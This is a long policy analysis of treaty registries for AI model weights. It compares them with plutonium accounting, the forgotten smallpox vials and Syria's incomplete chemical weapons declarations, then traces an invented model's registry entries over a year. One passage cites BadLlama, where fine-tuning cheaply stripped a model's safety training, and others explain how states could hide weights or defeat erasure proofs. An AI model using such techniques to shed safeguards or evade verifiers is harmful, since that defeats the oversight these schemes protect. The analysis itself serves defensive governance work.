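Researchers have started to design similar systems for AI. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a treaty rule that would require developers to send at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint, without revealing the checkpoint itself. This would put weights on record before training ended.

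*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic commitments to a data center's traffic. Devices on every cable to the outside would hash all traffic passing through and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would keep the data and later have to produce randomly chosen pieces in a secure facility, which would report only whether those pieces complied. The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as for spot checks on a model's blocks. The scheme would help a registry by making it risky for the operator to send weights out over a cable.

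*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check that an answer came from a particular model. The operator commits to the weights and to the intermediate results of the calculation. The verifier then follows a random path back through the network, and the operator opens only the values along it. But the method assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct. If a state committed to the wrong model, that model's answers would still pass the test.

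### Failed openings and missing entries

An honest mistake can make an opening fail. If a clerk changes one comma in the stored list, the hash no longer matches, and the other side cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether it was a mistake or fraud. The working draft proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, disclosing more information in stages until they can attribute it to error or cheating. A state could also refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost the secret number, and no calculation can force it to cooperate. A treaty should probably count an unexplained failure to open an entry as a breach, because otherwise a state could avoid opening it by claiming to have lost the number.

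The full list and its secret numbers would also be valuable to spies. A thief who had both could check the list against the root and would then have a target list authenticated by the state itself, whereas someone who stole an ordinary list could not be sure it was genuine.

A commitment cannot reveal a site that the state left out. If a country has five depots and commits to four, every opening will succeed and every inspection may go well. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of a challenge gives a state good reason to declare everything, which seems fair for a missile base that satellites might spot. Undeclared weights are harder to challenge. A single point on the North Korean grid covers about 1.9 by 1.4 kilometers, enough for hundreds of buildings. A drive that arrived the day after the commitment would also not make the entry "nothing here" false. The rival would first need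 some reason to suspect that spot, which the list cannot provide.

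## Incomplete declarations: smallpox virus and Syria's chemical weapons

Evidence that a declaration is incomplete has to come from outside it, from someone who finds the missing item by chance, hears about it from an insider or notices its effects elsewhere. Omissions involving smallpox virus and Syria's chemical weapons have been discovered in all of these ways. Nuclear inspectors can also check whether the quantities of material add up.

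### Balancing the books for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each facility counts and measures its material and gives the agency an itemized list of the type, quantity, form and location, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains. Inspectors compare the list with their own measurements and calculate a balance:

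opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should end the year with 105 kilograms. If inspectors find 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

The missing kilogram may be a measurement error. Suppose the typical error is 0.5 kilograms for each of the two stock figures and 0.2 kilograms each for receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the balance is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.76 kilograms. A store that had lost nothing would show a shortfall of a kilogram or more about one time in ten, so inspectors would ask questions before accusing anyone.

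Measurement errors matter more at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so it relies on cameras and seals as well as measurements.

The balance covers only the material a state has declared. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990. Samples that inspectors took from its equipment indicated several runs over three years, which the declared figures alone would not have shown. Krawec credits much of the agency's success to comparing states' declarations with inspectors' measurements and outside information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

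### Why copying breaks the balance

The equation works because removing a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves a kilogram less there. Someone who takes model weights normally copies them, which leaves the original in place. If an employee at a site with three copies secretly makes a fourth on a private drive and takes it home, inspectors will expect three copies and find three.

Adding a term for copies made on site does not help much. The expected count would then be the opening count plus copies received and made, minus copies sent away and deleted. But the number made would come from the site's own log, and someone making a secret copy would try to keep it out of that log.

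Storage devices can still be balanced because they are physical objects. If a site starts with 400 numbered drives, receives 20 and has inspectors watch it destroy 15, it should have 405. Counting drives involves no measurement error, so if inspectors find 404, the site has to explain where the missing one went. Losing even one drive would be serious, because it could hold several copies of a model. The balance would not reveal an employee who brought in an unnumbered drive and left with it, so guards would still have to search people at the door.

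Krawec suggests a similar inventory of a data center's hardware, including its storage units, but thinks this would be difficult for now because no international body has the power to demand one. A treaty on weights could create such a body.

A verifier can also balance outgoing data by comparing the traffic that leaves through a site's limiter with the answers and files the site meant to send, but measurement error could again hide a theft. DeepSeek's answers came to about 672 gigabytes a day in early 2025. If the verifier could not explain 1% of that, a thief could remove a terabyte in about five months without exceeding the margin. The verifier can also count decryption keys as issued, expired or still valid, but the count would not include secret copies.

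### Two freezers and a cardboard box

Smallpox virus resembles model weights more than plutonium does, because anyone with a live sample and a suitable laboratory can grow more. Accounting for it in grams would be meaningless, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has instead tried to limit who has the virus.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. About 75 laboratories had told WHO that they held the virus, and WHO asked them to destroy their samples or transfer them to a few approved centers. Since the mid-1980s only two places have had permission to keep the virus: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian government collection, which moved from Moscow to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994. The CDC has about 450 samples and Vector about 120. Both institutes keep inventories and report to WHO every year, and WHO teams inspect their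 safety and security every two years.

On July 1, 2014, a government scientist found cardboard boxes in a cold storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. The boxes contained 327 vials of biological material, six of them labeled "variola", the scientific name for smallpox virus. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. The CDC found the virus's DNA in all six variola vials and grew live virus from two. It destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO observers watched.

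The laboratory had passed from NIH to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972, and nobody seems to have gone through the boxes until staff began preparing to move to another site. The United States openly held hundreds of samples in Atlanta and had no obvious reason to hide six old vials, so this looks like a real oversight. But it lasted for decades in a country with a legal collection, good records and regular WHO inspections. The inspectors could not have found the vials because they were visiting a freezer almost 900 kilometers away.

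The discovery led NIH to search its other laboratories, where it found more forgotten material, including ricin and plague bacteria. Seven years later a worker found vials marked "smallpox" in a freezer in Pennsylvania, but the CDC determined that they contained vaccinia, the related virus used in the vaccine. Checking a suspicious file's hash is much quicker and safer than testing a vial.

The Soviet Union hosted the other of the two approved smallpox repositories. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the country was also secretly producing smallpox virus by the ton. If his account is right, WHO could learn very little about what the country held from the contents of the approved freezer. Outsiders learned about the program mainly from people who left it.

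### Counting fragments

WHO also restricts pieces of the virus's genome. Under its recommendations, no laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the genome, or about 37,000 of its roughly 186,000 DNA letters. Laboratories can use fragments of up to 500 letters without asking WHO. Nobody may make the complete virus from synthetic DNA.

The 20% rule applies to each laboratory separately, so five laboratories could each follow it and together hold the whole genome. This is why WHO also controls who receives the longer fragments. A weights treaty would have the same problem if a state split a model among several sites.

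In 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported that they had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox virus, from DNA they bought from a commercial supplier, reportedly for around $100,000. Scientists had already published the genome of smallpox virus, so the experiment suggested that a capable laboratory could recreate that virus without obtaining a vial of it. Even a perfect count of the world's vials would therefore not rule out someone producing smallpox virus.

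The vials are still dangerous, because growing virus from a live sample is easier than building it. But because the virus can be built, some of the work of prevention shifts to the companies that make DNA, which can check what customers order. The AI equivalent of building the virus is training a similar model from scratch, which a chip register is more likely to detect than an inventory of existing weights.

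The published genome is only partly comparable to model weights. At two bits per letter, the genome would fit in a file of about 47 kilobytes, but producing the virus from that file would still take a great deal of work. Someone who has a model's weights needs only suitable chips to run the model.

### What Syria declared

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It had to declare all its chemical weapons and production facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would supervise their destruction.

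The Chemical Weapons Convention requires much the same information as a declaration of weights would. A state declares the total quantity of each chemical and the precise location of every storage site, with an inventory listing the chemicals there by name and weight and the munitions by type and number. It also declares production plants, as well as laboratories and test sites built mainly for developing chemical weapons. States normally have 30 days to do this, but the OPCW's Executive Council asked Syria for its main figures within a week.

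Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and roughly 1,230 unfilled munitions. By the end of October 2013, inspectors had visited 21 of the sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach because of the civil war. All the declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW later confirmed that Syria had destroyed its declared production facilities.

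Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Middle East, points out that the OPCW had certified only the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria had declared, not that Syria had none left, as some people on social media concluded. The Syrian government itself later admitted that its first declaration was incomplete.

### How the gaps appeared

The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to go through the declaration with Syrian officials. It collected samples, interviewed people who had worked on the program and compared their accounts with the documents Syria provided. These methods can expose an omission even if nobody finds the missing weapon. For example, if a sample contains a nerve agent that the site's owner never mentioned, the owner has to explain how it got there.

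By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times because of investigators' discoveries, and 20 issues remained open, according to Al-Bab (2021). Each amendment made the declaration more complete, but the number of amendments made it harder to believe that the next version would be the last.

More direct evidence came from an attack in 2017, when sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun three years after Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations found impurities in the sarin that matched a chemical from Syria's original stockpile. Syria had either kept some of that chemical or made more in the same way, and neither possibility fit its declaration. Much like a lineage fingerprint, the impurities linked the sarin to its origin even though nobody had found the store it came from.

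In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, along with any chemical weapons it still had. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that Syria took none of the required steps by the deadline. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which Newsday describes as the first such sanction against a member state, but Syria still did not submit a complete declaration.

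### After the government fell

Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. The OPCW had a list of 26 declared locations, but its information suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved in the chemical weapons program. *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, published by the Israeli research center Alma, reports that OPCW teams had visited 19 sites by November 2025, only four of which the old government had declared.

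The inspectors used the same methods as before but had far better access. In August 2025 they sampled decaying, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. The new authorities also arranged interviews with former weapons experts and handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. By May the OPCW thought that at least four of the locations it had visited might have belonged on the declaration.

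Syria's new government reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but they were gone when inspectors visited in late January 2026. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed and reportedly destroyed by a local scrap yard, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The Syrian army opened an investigation. The cylinders may have been taken simply for their scrap value, but inspectors can no longer examine them to find out what they held.

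The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared locations. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. By June the government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. UN Geneva (2026) reported that access to sites and documents had made the discovery possible.

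Rudaw reported that the new government formally declared more of the old program in June. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) lists the additions as another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities. The new authorities were using the storage facilities to hold what they had found, so these were not missing from the 2013 declaration in the same sense as the other items.

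The latest account comes from a speech by the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, on November 24, 2026. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report from Syria's state news agency, says that the OPCW verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs found in May. This was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. In early November, another team identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

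The number of amendments must now exceed the 17 counted in 2021, but no later official count was found. Of 26 issues that the OPCW had raised since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that a completely accurate declaration might never be possible. One reason is that Israel bombed known chemical weapons stockpiles after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons.

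### Forgotten or hidden

The Bethesda vials and the Syrian bombs were both missing from the official lists, but the circumstances suggest different explanations. American officials found the vials themselves, reported them and let outsiders watch their destruction. The former Syrian government repeatedly amended its declaration after investigators found something, and it ignored a formal demand to complete it. It also kept weapons of the same types that had been used in attacks.

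In many cases, it is less clear whether an omission was deliberate. Al-Bab allows that some of Syria's early omissions may have been unintentional, which is plausible for a large program in the middle of a war. The barrels could have been buried to hide them or as a careless way to dispose of waste. A single missing item rarely settles the question, so a verifier has to look at how the state behaved before and after the discovery.

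| Evidence | What it exposed | Likely explanation | Would hidden weights leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing out a storeroom | Smallpox vials in Bethesda | Oversight | Yes, for forgotten drives |
| Accounts from insiders | The Soviet smallpox program | Concealment | Yes, if enough people knew |
| Chemical samples | Agents in buried barrels in Syria | Unclear | Rarely |
| Use in an attack | Sarin missing from Syria's declaration | Concealment | Only indirectly |
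| Documents and open access | Syrian bombs, rockets and a production site | Mostly concealment | For a secret training run more than a secret copy |

This distinction should affect how a treaty handles late additions. If every forgotten backup counted as a breach, a company that found one would be tempted to wipe it and say nothing. The state should be able to add it without a penalty if it reports the find promptly, preserves the drive and lets inspectors examine it. The registry should also record whether the state reported the omission before the verifier asked about it, because a state that volunteers 17 corrections looks quite different from one that makes them after inspectors have found the evidence.

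A state could abuse such an amnesty by keeping a secret copy for years and then, once it suspected that inspectors were close, announcing that it had just found an old backup. The amnesty should therefore not apply if the drive's records show that someone had recently used the copy.

### What hidden weights would leave behind

Accidental omissions should be easier to find for weights than for viruses. People had to search storage rooms by hand for smallpox vials, but a company can search all its connected disks for very large files and hash the ones it finds. A compressed or converted copy would have a different hash, but its size would still give engineers a reason to examine it. The search would miss disconnected drives, such as one left in a drawer. These are the closest equivalent to the boxes in Bethesda, and they too might be found during an office move.

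Concealed copies of model weights would be much harder to find than nerve agents, which can leave traces in soil and on equipment for years. A deleted file can leave recoverable pieces on a disk, and if the registry included hashes for small blocks of a model, one intact block might be enough to show that the disk had once held the model. But overwriting the disk, or encrypting it and destroying the key, leaves almost nothing to recover. If the state never declared the model, the registry would also have no hashes to compare with any recovered pieces.

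Using a hidden model would leave weaker evidence than using sarin. Doctors and chemists were able to examine victims and the ground at Khan Shaykhun. After a cyberattack, investigators would have the attacker's code and perhaps some messages, but not the weights of the model that wrote them. Most lineage fingerprints require access to the model, so investigators could not use them to connect the attack to a particular undeclared file. The attack might still show an ability that no declared model had, which would justify further questions.

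Interviews and documents are more likely to reveal a hidden model than an extra copy of a declared one. To train a large model in secret, a government would need engineers, chips, electricity and months of work. Some of the engineers might talk, and the work would leave purchase records, schedules, test results and training logs. Inspectors could look for inconsistencies in these records, such as a budget that paid for more chip time than the declared projects used. One person with a drive could secretly copy a declared model in a few minutes. The copying may leave a line in a server log, but the person who controls the server may be able to delete it.

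A verifier should therefore interview the people who manage storage as well as the researchers, and should ask for their records before revealing which model interests it. Logs from the building's doors, the limiters and the drive inventory would be especially useful because different people keep them, so someone who removed a copy would have to make all the logs agree. A treaty could also protect employees who report undeclared copies and let them contact the verifier without going through their own government.

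Syria's largest known omissions came to light more than a decade after its declaration, and only once the government that made it had fallen. Treaty drafters cannot count on a government falling, and a delay that long would be even more damaging for AI. A chemical weapon found after 12 years may still be dangerous, but by then a secret copy of a model could have run continuously, produced thousands of derivatives and been erased from the disk that first held it.

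## One model's registry entries over a year

Larch is an invented model, and its owner, sites and history are invented too. It has a trillion parameters at one byte each, so a full set of weights takes one terabyte. On January 1 the company that trained it has 2 master files, 3 backups and 40 replicas, spread over 4 sites. By the end of the year its engineers have made 60 derivatives and retired 45 of them.

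Larch's registry combines rules that the earlier cases suggested. It tracks stored copies by numbered drive, limits the number of running copies at each site, and identifies the model by its hashes.

### The first entry

| Field | Entry on January 1 |
|---|---|
| Registry number | 417, never reused |
| Owner and declaring state | Names and contacts |
| End of training | November 20 |
| Parent | None |
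| File hashes | SHA-256, one for each file |
| Canonical hash and Merkle root | 64 characters each |
| Lineage fingerprint | The value, with the version of the test that produced it |
| Status | In service |
| Master files | Drive 1 at site A, drive 2 at site B |
| Backups | Drive 3 at site B, drive 4 at site C, drive 5 at site D |
| Replica ceilings | A 22, B 18, C 10, D 0 |
| Replicas loaded at noon | A 18, B 14, C 8, D 0 |
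| Derivatives | None |
| Open incidents | None |

Site D is a vault without AI chips, so even one loaded copy there would be a breach. The ceilings for the other sites add up to 50 loaded copies, ten more than the company normally runs.

This entry differs from those in the national registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. Their status field would record whether a version was on the market or recalled, which suits a product but leaves no way to record that a model is in a vault. They would also let developers wait until just before public release to register, partly because developers try out many models that they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before then, for instance if its weights leak, and a treaty would have to require registration earlier.

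### Seven events

| Date | Event | What the state enters |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Engineers fine-tune Larch on medical texts | Derivative 417-1, with its own hashes, parent 417, and a master on drive 6 at site A |
| March 16 | Engineers round Larch's weights to four bits | Derivative 417-2, with its own hashes, parent 417, the rounding program, and a master on drive 7 at site A |
| May 18 | The company replaces vault D with vault E | Site E opens, drive 5 travels there, and site D becomes a former site |
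| July 7 | Drive 2 fails, and engineers restore its contents from drive 3 | Drive 8 at site B becomes a master, and drive 2 stays in the count until inspectors see it destroyed |
| September 2 | The company cannot explain 600 gigabytes that left site A in August | An open incident on 417 and 417-2, with the declared counts unchanged |
| October 14 | The company publishes 417-2 | A new entry, 502, with the status "public" and no count of copies |
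| December 9 | The company retires 417-1 | The status "retired" and the evidence of deletion, while the hashes and fingerprint stay |

The fine-tuned version has new hashes, so it needs its own record. A parentage test could check whether it descends from Larch. Its replicas should count toward Larch's existing ceilings. If each derivative had its own allowance of 50, 60 derivatives would raise the total ceiling from 50 to 3,050.

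The compressed version is easier to check. If the engineers use an agreed program that always rounds the same way, inspectors can run it on the declared master again and compare the hashes. A match would show that 417-2 came from Larch, which a fingerprint can only suggest. But the file is half the size, so the chips that held 40 replicas of Larch could hold about 80 of this version. The company would have to ask for higher ceilings or leave some memory unused.

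In May the company physically moves drive 5 from one vault to the other, so the number of backups stays at three. The state gives notice before the move. If the company sent the weights by cable instead, the state would have to report a new copy and then a deletion.

After the disk failure in July, the registry lists three master files for about two weeks, although only two work. The file on the broken drive still counts because someone might be able to repair the drive.

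Suppose the restored file's hash also fails to match. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray flipping one bit. The engineers could use block hashes to find the damaged 4-megabyte block, then copy that block from drive 1. The state should still report the mismatch and the repair, so that inspectors who later find the discarded file know why its hash is not on the list.

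The suspected theft is the hardest event to record. All the declared copies are still in place, and nobody knows whether another one exists. The 600 gigabytes could hold only 60% of Larch but all of 417-2, which takes up about 500 gigabytes, so the incident has to appear on both records. A state could also invent a theft to excuse in advance a secret copy that it expected inspectors to find. Reporting an incident should therefore give inspectors access to the site's door logs and its records of outgoing data. If the inspectors cannot explain the missing data, the incident should stay open even after the model is retired.

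Publication is the only one of the seven events that the company cannot reverse, so it should require the longest notice. McKernon and colleagues argue that regulators need to check an open model before release and hold it to a higher standard, because afterward there is no single point where anyone can cut off access. Publishing 417-2 also weakens the case for guarding Larch, since anyone can now download a version that behaves much like it. The company would reasonably ask for looser rules on the original. The treaty should specify in advance whether the company gets looser rules, or companies could publish a compressed version of a model to escape the rules on the full one.

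### From 29,200 notices to 48 lines

Suppose that each of the 40 replicas restarts once a day. If the state reports every load, it sends

40 × 365 = 14,600 notices a year

If it reports every deletion as well, the number doubles to 29,200, or 80 a day. That is about 14 times as many as the United States and Russia together sent each year under New START, and Larch is only one model. If the state instead declares a ceiling for each site and revises it monthly, it files

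4 × 12 = 48 lines a year

Software could easily send all 29,200 notices, so most of the burden would come from mistakes. If one notice in a thousand contained an error, the two governments would have to investigate about 29 discrepancies a year for this one model. At the same error rate, the 48 lines would produce one discrepancy in about 20 years. The number of discrepancies matters because, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns, an agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

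Under the less burdensome rule, the company could load up to ten more replicas without telling anyone. The verifier would not know when the service grew or shrank, or which servers had held the weights on a given day. Investigators would want that information for site A after the August incident.

The sites can keep it in their own logs and use a daily hash to fix the contents, as with a hidden declaration. The verifier would open the logs only after an incident or during an inspection, so it would still learn of an extra copy late.

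Once ceilings cover the replicas, most of the paperwork is for derivatives. Larch's 60 new versions and 45 retirements require 105 notices, more than twice the number of ceiling lines. McKernon and colleagues thought even compulsory quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers, so companies would probably push hard for a simpler way to list derivatives.

### Separate entries or one family

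The most thorough method is to give every derivative a full entry. With the 14 fields used for Larch, 60 derivatives would need 840 answers, many of them identical.

McKernon and colleagues suggest grouping related models into families, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines that differ only in dose strength. They note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and has since grown to at least fifty. Under their proposal, a new version needs a full submission only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by a set margin, such as 20%, in size, training computation, training data or a dangerous ability. For any other version, the developer reports only the name.

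Most of Larch's derivatives would need only a name under this rule, because they are no larger than Larch and their extra training is tiny compared with the original run. But a name wouldn't help an inspector identify an unknown file on a disk. For a treaty, the family entry would have to list each derivative's hash, and sixty hashes take up less than 2 kilobytes.

A short line for each child could list the hash, the parent, the kind of change, the status and the drive that holds the master copy. This would require 300 answers instead of 840. The state would file a full entry only if the child went to a site not listed for the family, gained a dangerous ability or became public.

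Companies would have an incentive to put every model they make into one family. McKernon and colleagues would discourage this by applying the requirements of the most capable member to the whole family. If one of Larch's derivatives turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the company would have to guard the whole family as closely as that model, so it would have a reason to register that model separately. Members would also need to have the same security and degree of openness. This is why 417-2 leaves the family in October and becomes entry 502, with Larch still listed as its parent.

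Their proposal would also start a new family for any version that a developer deploys more than two years after the first registration, because better methods can make a later model more capable at the same size. A treaty could adopt this rule as long as the new family's entry listed its parent in the old one. Otherwise, the record of Larch's descent would break every two years.

### Changes too small to report

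Engineers working on Larch may save a new version every hour. Reporting every version would bring back the burden that the ceilings removed, so some changes have to be exempt.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit further training of an existing model by the amount of computation used. It would prohibit runs above 10²³ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Smaller runs would need neither a report nor approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If Larch uses all its parameters on every token, 10²² operations are enough to train it on about 1.7 billion tokens, or well over a billion words.

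That leaves a lot of room for changes that nobody has to report. McKernon and colleagues point out that later training uses far less computation than the original run but can affect behavior disproportionately. They cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. The threshold makes sense for Scher and colleagues, who mainly want to stop models from becoming more capable, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model will still refuse a dangerous request.

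Repeated small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose the company trains Larch further once a month, using 9 × 10²¹ operations each time. Each run is below the reporting threshold, but after 12 runs the total is 1.08 × 10²³ operations, which would have been illegal as a single run.

The remedy is to count all computation since the last version the state reported, and to apply the prohibition to a separate total that is never reset. The second monthly run would then bring the reporting total to 1.8 × 10²² and trigger a notice. The state would report every second month, and the twelfth run would be prohibited.

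The 20% rule for families has a similar gap if each new version is compared with the one just before it. Four successive increases of 19% would double a model's size (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without a full submission. If each version is instead compared with the last one that had a full entry, the second increase brings the total to 42%, which exceeds the limit.

No measure of an edit's size will catch every important change, so it seems better to exempt versions by how long they last and where they go. A checkpoint that stays on the machines that made it and is deleted within a week could appear only in the site's log. Any version that the company keeps longer, moves or puts into service would get its own line in the family entry, so none could be left out because someone judged the change to be minor. The thresholds would then determine which versions need new safety tests.

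Negotiators could also approve some routine changes in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest this for small adjustments to the training procedure, which the developer would report as it made them. Rounding Larch's weights with an agreed program would be a good candidate for advance approval, since inspectors can repeat it.

### Proving that a device is empty

When the company retires 417-1 in December, the verifier needs evidence that the weights are gone. Deleting a file normally removes only its listing and leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. The company could also show inspectors an empty folder while keeping the file in another.

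In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a way to show that a small device had kept nothing. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the device enough random numbers to fill all its writable memory.
2. The device stores the numbers, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The device sends the numbers back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

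A device that secretly kept some old data would not have room for all the numbers, and it could not compress them because they are random. It would therefore fail to return the ones it could not store.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a shorter answer. In their method, the device calculates a hash-like value that requires a secret key, and the key is the last few numbers the verifier sends. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, by which time it must have stored all the other numbers. It could calculate an ordinary hash as the numbers arrived, without ever storing them. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the numbers took about 59 seconds and the fastest calculation took another 28.

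The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. A government that owns the hardware could violate all three conditions. For example, it could build a drive that reports 8 terabytes of storage but has 9.

The easiest way for a server to cheat is to pass the random numbers to a second machine, keep the weights, and fetch the numbers when the verifier asks for them. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this trivially defeats the older methods. They designed three methods that still work if the connection to the second machine is relatively slow. The verifier asks for small pieces of the stored data and allows too little time to fetch them from elsewhere.

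*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) is the first practical comparison of such methods. It tested seven on three small devices, each with less than half a megabyte of memory, and none was best in every setting. The methods that still work when a device has outside help cannot guarantee that its whole memory is clean. In one example, the guarantee covers 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory. If the same share applied to a server with 15 terabytes of disks, 1.5 terabytes would remain in doubt, enough to hold all of Larch.

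### Wiping an AI server

*Memory Wipes*, a blog post by samdorey, adapts one of the methods by Bursuc and colleagues for AI hardware. Sending random data to a whole rack of servers would take two to three hours, so each server generates its own data from a short starting value. Each piece depends on earlier pieces, so a missing piece is slow to recreate. The verifier then requests pieces at random and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In that time the test server's processor could calculate 40,900 hashes, but recreating a missing piece would take at least 65,536, so the server can answer in time only if it has stored the piece.

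On this basis, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 servers would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks. Including 15 terabytes of disks, it could take more than 24 hours. In a test, one drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second slowed to an average of about 160 once its fast cache was full.

Random questions work well for finding a large hidden file. If the company kept Larch on an 8-terabyte drive, the weights would take up an eighth of the space, and 100 questions would almost certainly reveal them. A 100-megabyte adapter would take up so little space that the verifier would need about 240,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding it.

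Some memory has to be left unwiped to hold the software that performs the wipe. According to samdorey, this should take less than a gigabyte, which is far too small for Larch but large enough for several adapters or a decryption key. All connected devices, including network switches because they have their own memory, also have to be wiped at the same time. Otherwise the weights could move from one device to another and back.

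For master files and backups, destroying the drive is simpler. Drive 6 costs very little compared with the model, and inspectors can watch a machine shred the drive. Shredding also destroys traces of data that overwriting might leave behind. Gil-Pons and colleagues explain that erasure proofs were designed to remove malicious software, not to prevent laboratory recovery of old data.

Wiping makes more sense for AI servers, which are too expensive to shred. But wiping them when 417-1 is retired would achieve little, since the same servers will go on running Larch and the company could fine-tune it again. Wiping would be more useful when the company removes the whole model family from a site, as the last check before inspectors close the record.

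Even good evidence covers only the device in front of the inspectors. If an engineer had copied 417-1 to a private drive in June, the shredding of drive 6 in December would have looked the same.

### Why retired entries stay

Deletion also destroys evidence, because some of the checks that Baker and colleagues describe rerun part of a model's past work, which requires the weights as well as stored training data or users' prompts. The state should therefore announce a retirement in advance, perhaps by 30 days, so that the verifier can finish any checks it has started. Keeping users' prompts for this purpose could lead to leaks. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose a random sample from hashes of the data, without seeing the data, so that the company has to keep only the sample.

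The registry should keep a model's entry after its weights are deleted. At the end of the year, the entries cover 61 models: Larch, 15 active derivatives and 45 retired ones. If the state erased the entries for retired models, inspectors who found a forgotten drive could recognize only 16 of the 61 by their hashes. With the full list, a match with a retired model would show that its deletion had been incomplete. Erasing the entry for 417-1 would also remove its training computation from the running total for any model descended from it, so the company could use retirement to reset the total.

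A state may object that a permanent list gives rivals a history of its research, including failed versions. It could keep the retired entries hidden behind a commitment and open one only when inspectors found a file that might match. It would have to keep the secret numbers for those entries as long as the treaty lasted, because a copy of 417-1 taken in June would still run ten years later.
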